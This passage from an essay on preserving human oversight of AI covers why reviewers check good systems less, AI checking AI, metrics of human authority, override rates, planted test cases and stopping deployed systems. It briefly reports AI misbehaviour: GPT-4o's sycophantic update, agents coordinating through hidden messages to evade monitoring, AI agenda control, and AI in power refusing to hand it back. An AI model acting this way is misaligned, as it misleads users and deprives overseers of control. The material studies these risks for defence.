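Records from coding agents offer some support for the idea that habit plays a part. Full automatic approval doubled as people gained experience with Claude Code, but Anthropic notes that the software asks users to approve every action by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the setting to suit themselves. The longest stretches of unsupervised work also nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. This increase was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced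 jumps. The typical stretch, however, stayed at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study.

### Why people check a good system less

Even someone who carefully weighs whether each check is worth the time and effort, rather than acting out of habit, will check less as a system improves. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) showed this for human subordinates. In its model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one. The supervisor can also investigate them, but this takes time and effort. If she learns enough, she picks the project that suits her best. Otherwise she approves the recommendation, because a blind choice could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision, even though the supervisor keeps formal authority.

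The supervisor's gain from investigating depends on how good the recommendation is likely to be:

gain from checking = B(1 - ap)

Suppose a manager approves her subordinate's favourite project without checking it. If the subordinate knows which projects are good, she gets on average 80% of the value of her own best project. Otherwise she gets nothing. If there is a 60% chance that the subordinate knows, she can expect 48% of that value without checking, so checking gains her the other 52%. If the subordinate becomes better informed and the chance rises to 95%, checking gains her only 24%. Checking takes as much work as before, so she does less of it. Overload and urgent deadlines also lead her to approve more without looking.

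Checking subordinates less can be sensible because, in the model, they work harder to find good projects when they expect fewer refusals. This reason does not apply to an AI system, which does not lose motivation when people overrule it.

A supervisor may also misjudge how well an AI system serves her aims. If she believes that a is 0.8 when it is 0.5, she will estimate the gain from checking at 24% of B instead of about 53%. B also covers only her own interests. In a benefits office, the claimant loses most from a wrong refusal but has no say in how carefully anyone checks.

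Some organisations let a subordinate act first and reverse the decision later if necessary. Aghion and Tirole point out that a supervisor will intervene only if the loss from the decision is larger than the loss from reversing it. On a gradual pathway, each loss may be too small to justify intervention even when the total is large.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation where a worker and an AI system both look for good options. The more often the AI system succeeds, the less often the worker's own search affects the outcome, so the worker puts in less effort.

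In one version, the AI system has the final say and the worker's chance of success is 1 minus the system's. Suppose the worker's preferred option gives the organisation 80% of the best possible value, and the worker always finds it when there is no AI. If the organisation adds an AI system that succeeds half the time, the worker's chance of success drops to 50%, and the organisation gets only 70% of the best value on average. The organisation does better than it did without AI only if the system succeeds more than 75% of the time.

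An organisation might therefore prefer a less reliable AI system, or give the worker the final say. Workers in the model search harder when the decision is theirs, which is a practical reason to leave formal authority with people. But their effort still falls as the AI system improves, and an organisation with a perfect system would not need that effort.

### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less carefully when they have better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide, for 44 job applications each, whether the applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how each person had scored. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

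Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or nearly always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters judged 12 applications with feedback, then 32 without it. The estimates below cover only the 32 applications judged without feedback and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

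| AI support | Seconds per application | Share of AI advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Not applicable | 72.3% |
| About 75% accurate | 30 | 53% | 75.4% |
| About 85% accurate | 19 | 74% | 74.4% |
| Nearly perfect | 19 | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, far more than chance would explain. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that accounted for recruiters' confidence. The group with the weaker AI did better on this score, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

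The study's clearest finding is that people worked harder when they knew that their AI was poor. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, although the study's title suggests that good AI makes people inattentive. Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that anyone who makes the effort will reach the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

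Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a very different lesson from the same figures, which is that the company would have done better without the recruiters. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time because they overruled it. Collins also doubts that another experiment would find the same difference in accuracy. The instructions gave the better AI a higher accuracy figure but also described it more warmly, so recruiters may have responded to the wording. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

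The experiment suggests that extra effort helps only when reviewers can tell which of the system's answers are wrong. Caseworkers may have an advantage that these recruiters lacked, because they can phone a claimant or ask for another document, so the experiment does not show that human review of benefits claims is useless.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, when the task bored them or when they trusted the AI. Some of this is reasonable, since careful checking of trivial work wastes time. But these are self-reports, and they do not show how many errors anyone missed.

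### Paying people to stay alert

An office could pay reviewers to check more carefully, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Knowledge at Wharton describes their research in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

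Suppose a careful check in the invented office takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents and catches 90% of errors. The office pays a bonus for every claim that ends with the right decision. If the system is wrong on 10% of claims, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 9 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $5.56 to make checking worthwhile. At a 2% error rate it has to be $27.78, and at 0.1% more than $550. Most of this money would be wasted, because nearly every decision was right before the reviewer looked at it.

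Planting errors would make it cheaper to reward careful reviewing. If the office put deliberate errors into 5% of claims and paid reviewers just over $11 for each one they caught, the bonuses would cost about 50 cents a claim. This works only while reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, and the office has to remove any planted errors they miss before the decisions reach claimants.

Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that organisations do better with AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to check for errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows that better AI or stronger incentives may not raise quality if workers respond by changing how much they delegate and verify.

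### Competition and the cost of human checks

Competition can lead firms to drop a check that they would all prefer to keep. Suppose two lenders each have a person check the AI's loan decisions. The check costs $3 an application and prevents mistakes that would cost $4, so it saves each lender a net $1 an application. It also takes a day. If one lender drops the check and answers at once, some of the other's customers will switch, shifting profit worth $5 an application to the faster lender.

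The first lender to drop the check gives up $1 per application and gains $5. The second lender would then lose $4 more per application by keeping the check than by dropping it, so it drops the check too. Each lender ends up $1 per application worse off than when both had the check. A rule requiring both lenders to keep it would solve the problem.

States have a harder time agreeing on such a rule. An air-defence crew that waits for a commander's approval may act too late, and no higher authority can make the opposing side wait too. Oberman points out that the domestic regulators who would enforce a limit on reliance use AI themselves, so they may come to depend on the same systems.

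A benefits office has no competitors, but it has a budget. In the invented office, eight reviewers who spend four minutes on every claim catch 8.6 errors a day when the system is wrong on 2% of claims. If each reviewer costs $200 a day, the office pays about $185 for each error caught. If the system's error rate falls to 0.2%, the same reviewers catch fewer than one error a day, and the office pays about $1,850 for each.

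Suppose a wrong refusal costs the office $500 in appeals and corrections and the claimant $3,000. At the old error rate, the reviewers save the office money. At the new, lower rate, the office saves money by dismissing them, although each error they catch still spares a claimant more than it costs to find. Dismissing them can look even more reasonable if caseworkers have stopped questioning the system out of habit, because the override rate then falls and managers may conclude that the review was never needed.

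There is little direct evidence of competitive pressure. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that without AI tools "we will be behind", because other people were using them. That is a reason to adopt AI, but only indirectly a reason to stop checking it. Some pressures favour checks. Customers may leave a lender whose mistakes they can see, and courts may make it pay for the harm. In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, some organisations may delay using advanced AI because oversight would cost too much. Anthropic's study of Claude Code suggests that users were still giving agents less independence than the agents could handle, so any race to remove checks had not gone as far as the technology allowed.

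### When AI systems check other AI systems

An organisation that can't afford human checks may give the checking to another AI system. Suppose the invented office's system makes 200 wrong decisions a month and an AI reviewer misses 10% of them, which leaves 20. If a second AI reviewer also misses 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only two remain, a joint miss rate of 1%. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, 12 remain and the joint miss rate is 6%.

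The 60% figure is invented, and the true one would depend on the two systems and the kind of error. The reviewers could make the same error because they learned from similar data, because one company built both on the same model, or because both accepted the same forged payslip. A second reviewer that reads the first one's explanation may repeat its reasoning. It would probably catch more errors if it used different information, such as tax records.

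To detect shared mistakes, the office would have to give both reviewers the same errors and count how many neither caught. Testing them separately would not reveal the problem, since each could catch 90% of errors whether or not their mistakes are related. Out of 1,000 planted errors, about 10 should get past both reviewers if their mistakes are unrelated, compared with about 60 in the example with shared errors.

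People and AI systems can also miss the same dangers. Anthropic's hired testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have been expected to refuse about 16, based on how often they refused such commands overall. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as well.

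*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, also objects that if one AI system verifies another, somebody has to verify the verifier. Since a person remains accountable for the result, the chain ends with a human reviewer whose time is limited. More accurate AI may not help that reviewer much, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors.

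There is still a good case for AI reviewers. Anthropic's automated check did far better than the testers, even though the two shared blind spots. The company also used AI to search more transcripts for misconduct than any human team could have read. Neither AI reviewer had to be independent of human judgement to be useful.

An AI reviewer can also direct human attention without replacing it. In the invented office, it could pick the 60 riskiest claims each day for the human reviewer to read closely. It would not have to judge every claim correctly, as long as it ranked them by risk well enough.

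The office's monthly sample of 1,000 claims partly answers the objection that the AI reviewer itself needs checking. It would also let the office estimate how many errors the reviewer misses, about as precisely for a million claims as for 10,000.

Sampling is harder when AI systems from several organisations deal with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that such interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The dangers they list include agents coordinating through hidden messages to evade monitoring, and agents communicating in ways people can no longer understand.

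The benefit of AI review also depends on how much new work it has to cover. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, better screening halves an agency's error rate, but AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals. A software company would have the same problem if it used the time it saved on review to run three times as many agents, but a benefits office could avoid it because the number of people who need help does not triple when review becomes faster.

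## Measuring how much authority people still hold

An organisation can hand most of its decisions to AI systems without changing its rules about who is in charge, so those rules may not show how much authority people still hold. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring that authority by counting the groups of people and AI systems that can settle a decision. Moon, a mathematician, and Boudreaux, a policy researcher, work at RAND, an American research institute. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision.

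### Counting the groups that can decide

A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision, whatever the other members want. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, the minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three members. A group of four is decisive but not minimal, because it could lose a member and still win the vote.

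Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle which decisions), the size of the minimal coalitions, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems). They recommend tracking composition over time, because no single change is likely to look alarming.

Suppose the invented benefits office has a five-person committee that approves changes to its services, and the office replaces the committee members with AI systems one at a time.

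| Members of the invented committee | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI system | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 person, 4 AI systems | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 AI systems | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With three people and two AI systems, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human, so people can win a vote by themselves only if all three agree. With two people and three AI systems, no minimal coalition is all human, but one is all AI, so the AI systems can win every vote on which they agree.

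Minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so an office that tracked only their size would see no change. The first replacement causes the largest drop in all-human coalitions, removing six of the ten, although the remaining four people can still easily outvote the AI system. The third replacement is more serious because people can then no longer win a vote without an AI member's support.

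### Three ways people lose authority

People can lose authority because fewer of them take part in decisions, which Moon and Boudreaux call *human disenfranchisement*. If the invented office automated some of the committee's work and cut the committee from five people to three, two people could settle a decision that used to need three. The number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three, although every coalition would still be all human.

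In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the group that makes decisions. For example, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system called SKAI a seat on its board in October 2025. SKAI can vote on matters that include the fund's strategy and finances (Marabai, 2025, *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*). It later took part in a board meeting about the fund's results for the first nine months of the year (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*).

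Fergana News asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt. We can't tell from a coalition count, because the count would be the same whether or not the other directors took SKAI seriously. A single vote also rarely decides the result. On a hypothetical board of six people and one AI system, the AI's vote would change the result only if the people split three to three.

SKAI may have more influence through its advice than through its vote. *First in the Region* (2025), an announcement by the fund Samruk-Kazyna, describes how the system analyses internal documents and board decisions going back to 2008 to help the board make better-informed decisions. If the directors come to rely on that analysis, it could affect even their unanimous decisions.

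*AI agenda control* means an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called this the subtlest of the three because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

Suppose the invented committee still has five human members and needs to clear a backlog of claims. All five would choose to hire more caseworkers if someone suggested it. An AI system writes a shortlist of three options, all of which involve more automation. The five people hold a proper vote, and all ten minimal coalitions are human, but none of them can choose to hire caseworkers. Counting coalitions would reveal this only if the count included options missing from the shortlist, which whoever did the counting would have to know about.

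An AI system could control the result without leaving anything out. Suppose the committee compares two options at a time, and the winner of the first vote faces the remaining option. Its members rank the options as follows:

- Two prefer hiring to software, and software to overtime.
- Two prefer software to overtime, and overtime to hiring.
- One prefers overtime to hiring, and hiring to software.

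Hiring beats software by three votes to two, software beats overtime by four to one, and overtime beats hiring by three to two. If the committee votes on two options first and then votes between the winner and the third, the third will win. An AI system that knew the members' preferences and set the order of votes could therefore pick the winner, even though every member saw all three options and voted freely.

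People can have the same power over an agenda. The Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt kept all its votes, but the paper it was given did not mention income averaging. A committee is better protected if its members can add options, change the order of votes or reject the whole list. The invented office could also test its AI system's shortlists. Staff would occasionally write a shortlist without seeing the system's version, and the office would count how often the committee chose something the system had left out.

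### What the model cannot show

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Everyone outside it could agree and still not settle anything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close an institution is to this point, beyond which the loss of human authority might be irreversible. One reason Boudreaux gives in the interview with RAND is that AI systems in control might not agree to give power back.

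There can be only one minimal coalition whether AI or people are in control. A committee of five people that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition, made up of all five members. A human dictatorship also has only one, made up of the dictator alone. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know how large the coalition is and who belongs to it.

A more basic limit is that the model cannot show whether AI members serve human interests. The committee with two people and three AI systems has the same ten coalitions whether the AI systems carry out the public's wishes or ignore them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) addresses how people could collectively control an AI system, which the coalition count does not cover. It models the system as a rule for combining people's preferences, so researchers can test whether the rule meets standards used to judge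 voting systems.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures human power by people's ability to achieve their goals. By that measure, an AI committee member that removed obstacles for claimants could increase human power even though it had taken a person's seat. But the paper does not examine people's ability to influence one another's power, which is a large part of what voting on a committee gives them. People might also be able to achieve their goals only while the AI systems kept helping.

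Coalition counts can also hide a lack of independence. If the two AI members of a five-member committee run on the same model, they may always vote together, and would then need only one of the three people to join them to win. If the people voted at random, the pair would win 87.5% of the time, while one member voting independently would be on the winning side about 69% of the time.

An all-human coalition may still be unrepresentative. In the invented office, three managers might settle every decision while no claimant could influence them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledge that such an assessment depends on how one judges which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

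### Requiring a minimum of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

On the committee with two people and three AI systems, a rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would prevent the AI members from deciding alone. The two people could block any proposal they both opposed, but they would still need an AI member's vote to pass anything, including a proposal to switch off a system already in use. To be able to stop a system without an AI member's agreement, people would need either three of the five seats or a separate right to stop it.

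An organisation could also satisfy the rule with people who approve everything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little practical effect. Measuring authority therefore requires evidence about how people actually make decisions, as well as the coalition count.

### Warning signs in everyday work

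In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system has authority over. He thinks the trends matter more than any single figure. He and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

Very short decision times are strong evidence that people are not really deciding. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that military officers took as little as 20 seconds to approve an AI targeting system's outputs, and that they mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic without examining how the system had classified its targets.

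Moderate decision times are harder to interpret. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with a nearly perfect AI followed most of its advice but took about as long as recruiters without AI, so decision times alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

The hypothetical office could measure scope by listing the kinds of decisions its system makes without a person. The list might begin with eligibility and later include payment amounts and fraud referrals. A simple count would give changing a payment date the same weight as stopping a payment, so the office would also need to record how many people each decision affects and how badly a mistake could hurt them.

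Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies. In the economy, they would track AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of companies' major decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, how common and deep relationships between people and AI become, and how AI changes the way culture spreads. Their political measures include the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them, and the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and propaganda. They would also measure how much democratic processes still influence policy.

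The last of these comes closest to measuring authority, but it is one of the hardest to measure, because researchers would have to estimate what a government would have done if people had voted differently. The complexity of laws is easier to measure but is weaker evidence about AI, since laws can become complicated without it.

Counting public participation could be misleading too. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes a public consultation that checks every participant's identity but lets them write with AI. Officials often treat well-argued or numerous submissions as a sign that people care about an issue. Once AI makes such submissions easy to write, officials can misread public opinion even if every submission is genuine.

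*Memetic Capture* (2026) develops the cultural measures into a single index. It combines the share of popular works that people create, the share of distribution decisions that people make, the amount of cultural contact between people, and the diversity of AI-generated and AI-selected culture. Each country would choose how much weight to give each part.

A combined score can hide the change that matters most. Suppose four equally weighted parts all start at 0.7, giving an index of 0.7. If the score for distribution falls to 0.3 while those for creation and human contact each rise to 0.9, the index stays at 0.7. People would be making more of the culture, but AI systems would decide much more of what anyone saw, much as an AI that writes a shortlist limits what a person can choose. The four scores are therefore more informative when reported separately.

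### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the easiest of Boudreaux's warning signs to collect, because most review software already records it. If reviewers change only wrong decisions, it depends on two things:

override rate = error rate × detection rate

The error rate is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, and the detection rate is the share of those errors that reviewers correct. Suppose caseworkers in the invented office review all 10,000 decisions a month. The system is wrong on 2% of them and the caseworkers correct 80% of the errors, so the override rate is 1.6%. A year later, the override rate is 0.4%.

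Forty overrides a month could mean that the system has improved, with its error rate falling to 0.5% while caseworkers still catch 80% of the errors. It could also mean that the error rate is still 2% but caseworkers now catch 20% of the errors instead of 80%, perhaps because they are tired or have come to trust the system too much.

The override rate would also fall if the office stopped sending every decision to a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If only a quarter of the errors reached a caseworker, the office would again have 40 overrides, even if the caseworkers were as careful as before.

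| Invented office, per month | Wrong decisions | Errors that reach a reviewer | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| The system improved | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewers got worse | 200 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Fewer errors reached reviewers | 200 | 50 | 40 | 160 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell whether the office was missing 10 errors a month or 160. Some overrides may also be mistakes. Reviewers who wrongly changed 0.4% of the system's correct decisions would produce about 39 overrides a month without catching any errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that high correction rates do not necessarily show good oversight, and recommends examining individual cases as well as the figures.

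The benefits office could look for errors that got past its reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for companies that use AI in their own research. The companies would record the defects in AI-generated work, whether a person had reviewed the work, and how long each defect took to find. At the benefits office, though, many errors might never be found. If one in ten missed errors led to a successful appeal, the office would hear about one error a month if the system had improved and 16 if its reviewers had got worse. It would probably hear about them only after a long delay.

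*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the decisions on which reviewers agreed with the AI. Staff who redid 1,000 approved claims from scratch would expect to find about one error if the system had improved and 16 if the reviewers had got worse. This check uses real claims and would work well here, but it takes as much effort as the office's monthly sample.

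### Planting cases with known answers

A *planted test case* is a case with a known answer that an organisation mixes into a reviewer's ordinary work to measure the detection rate directly. If the invented office planted 100 wrong decisions, its caseworkers would catch about 80 if they were as good as before and about 20 if they had got worse. Chance would typically move either result by about four, so the office could easily tell them apart. An override rate of 0.4% implies that the system is wrong on 0.5% of claims if the detection rate is 80%, and on 2% of claims if it is 20%.

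Detecting a gradual decline would require more planted cases. The office would need about 1,000 in each period to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. It should add them before it selects claims for review. If it put them straight into the reviewers' queue, it would not notice that most errors never reached the reviewers.

Airports have used this method for years. In *threat image projection*, software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to an X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The security officer presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the software immediately shows whether it added the item. If it did, the officer checks the bag again without the added image. At many European airports, officers who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

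The largest study of how well this works covered almost 1.2 million planted images and 728 officers at one European airport over four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared officers' scores on the planted images with their results in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images measured a skill that officers used on real threats.

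The scores also made officers look better than they were. Officers caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, less than their average on planted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting an officer who catches 90% of planted images to catch 90% of real threats. The scores are more useful for comparing officers or tracking their performance over time.

Judging an individual takes many planted cases. About 100 images per officer were enough to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. That is good enough for comparing groups, but decisions about someone's job require a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have required 357 images per officer in the first six months and 728, more than any officer saw, in the last six.

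More images were needed because the average score had risen above 90%, which made it hard to distinguish good officers from very good ones. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had come to recognise the planted images. A rising score on planted cases can therefore be as ambiguous as a falling override rate, unless an organisation keeps replacing the cases with new ones of similar difficulty.

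Some planted images had flaws that made them easy to recognise as fakes, so an officer could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 planted images. Judging by the ratings, 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items added to loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items added to a bag.

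The same problem could mislead the benefits office. Suppose its planted errors look odd, so caseworkers catch 80% of them but only 20% of real errors. With an override rate of 0.4%, the office would repeat its original mistake, now with a test that appeared to support it. It would conclude that the system was wrong on 0.5% of claims when the true figure was 2%.

Making realistic errors takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes testing AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first errors were too basic, and the AI models found them too easily. To make better ones, the researchers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. For example, they removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The benefits office could similarly remove a note about irregular earnings from a file and see whether the caseworker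 asks for it.

That test did not measure false alarms, and neither did the airport study. An office can measure them by planting correct decisions too and counting how many its caseworkers wrongly reject. Otherwise, caseworkers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Planting cases can also change the behaviour it measures. Airports plant threats partly because people tend to miss rare threats, so detection might fall if the planting stopped. Immediate feedback is also risky, because an officer who learns that no threat was planted may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests for this reason, and because these tests also cover other parts of the job, such as searching bags by hand.

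A benefits office could run its own covert tests by submitting invented claims through the same channels real claimants use. This would test the whole process, including whether a caseworker's rejection of the AI's decision takes effect. If the payment software carried out the AI's decision anyway, claimants would not be protected even if caseworkers caught most of the AI's errors.

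## Stopping a system already in use

An office can measure its AI system's errors accurately and still leave the system running, much as Robodebt continued for 32 months after a tribunal member first explained why it was unlawful. Someone must have the authority to stop the system and accept the consequences of doing so. They usually also have to act before the evidence is complete, because the most convincing evidence comes after the harm has happened.

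### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could have restricted cars easily in 1910, but nobody had yet seen heavy car traffic. Fifty years later the traffic was obvious, but half the city's residents lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

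Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to favour technologies that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be mistakes.

Some invented figures show how the dilemma can prevent a stop. Suppose a national agency runs many offices like the invented benefits office, all using the same AI system. The agency suspects the system is doing slow harm that would eventually cost claimants $100 million. Over five years the evidence gets stronger, but the offices also dismiss caseworkers and connect other services to the system, so the cost of stopping rises by about 60% a year. Stopping is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected harm, which is $100 million multiplied by the probability that the harm is real.

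| Year | Probability that the harm is real | Expected harm ($ million) | Cost of stopping ($ million) | Net gain from stopping ($ million) | Net gain if the cost never exceeds $24 million ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 15 | -5 | -5 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 24 | -4 | -4 |
| 3 | 35% | 35 | 38 | -3 | 11 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 61 | -11 | 26 |
| 5 | 60% | 60 | 98 | -38 | 36 |

Stopping never looks worthwhile. It comes closest in year three, and after that the cost of stopping grows faster than the evidence for it. On these figures, the agency makes no mistake in any single year, yet by year five claimants face a 60% chance of losing $100 million.

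The example favors an agency that waits, because it assumes stopping in year five would still prevent all the harm. It also assumes the agency cares about claimants' losses as much as its own.

If the agency could hold the cost at $24 million, stopping would be worthwhile from year three. But holding it there would also cost money, because the agency would have to keep enough caseworkers in practice and delay new services that depend on the system. In year two, it would not know that the evidence was going to get stronger. Suppose another year of study will either raise the probability to 35% or reduce it to zero. If 20% is a fair estimate beforehand, the chance of the bad result must be about 57%, since 57% of 35% is 20%. Stopping would be worth $11 million after the bad result, so holding the cost down for that year is worth at most 57% of that, or about $6.3 million.

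An agency that counted only half of the claimants' losses would wait until year four to stop the system, even if the cost of stopping were held down. Such undercounting would be common, because those who pay for a stop are seldom the people it protects.

### A flattering update that lasted a few days

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

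The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, most of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery, and the release process did not include a test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

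The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could have exposed many people.

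This model was easy to withdraw because OpenAI owned it, needed nobody's permission and still had the previous version, and because users had not had time to depend on the new one. An institution facing slow harm would have few of these advantages. It might also find the problem harder to notice, since this model's manner changed within two days and the contrast made the problem obvious.

The testers' experience is more relevant to slow harm, because early evidence of it is often an impression that nobody can quantify, and favourable figures can easily outweigh it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of such impressions even when the figures look good. It did not specify how strong an impression has to be, so the next decision will also depend on who takes part and how confident they feel.

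### Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI had much more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o itself. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days by then. OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade, not a response to harm, although it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. The episode is therefore more useful for understanding the difficulties of stopping a system than for understanding how anyone decides to stop one.

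Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o, for example in professional work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called the loss a "huge blow". Others objected mainly to having no choice, and posts that described the change as forced on users tended to use the language of rights. The posts show some users' reasons for being upset, but they came from only 381 accounts and can't be used to estimate how many users felt that way.

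OpenAI reversed its decision within days. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported on 11 August that paying users could have the model back. Chief executive Sam Altman announced its return on X the next day, according to *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). VentureBeat reports that he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his later view of the episode.

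OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded, and this time the company did not reverse its decision when users protested again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had made its newer models warmer and better at creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A Chinese news report, ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, reports that about thirty protesters held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters.

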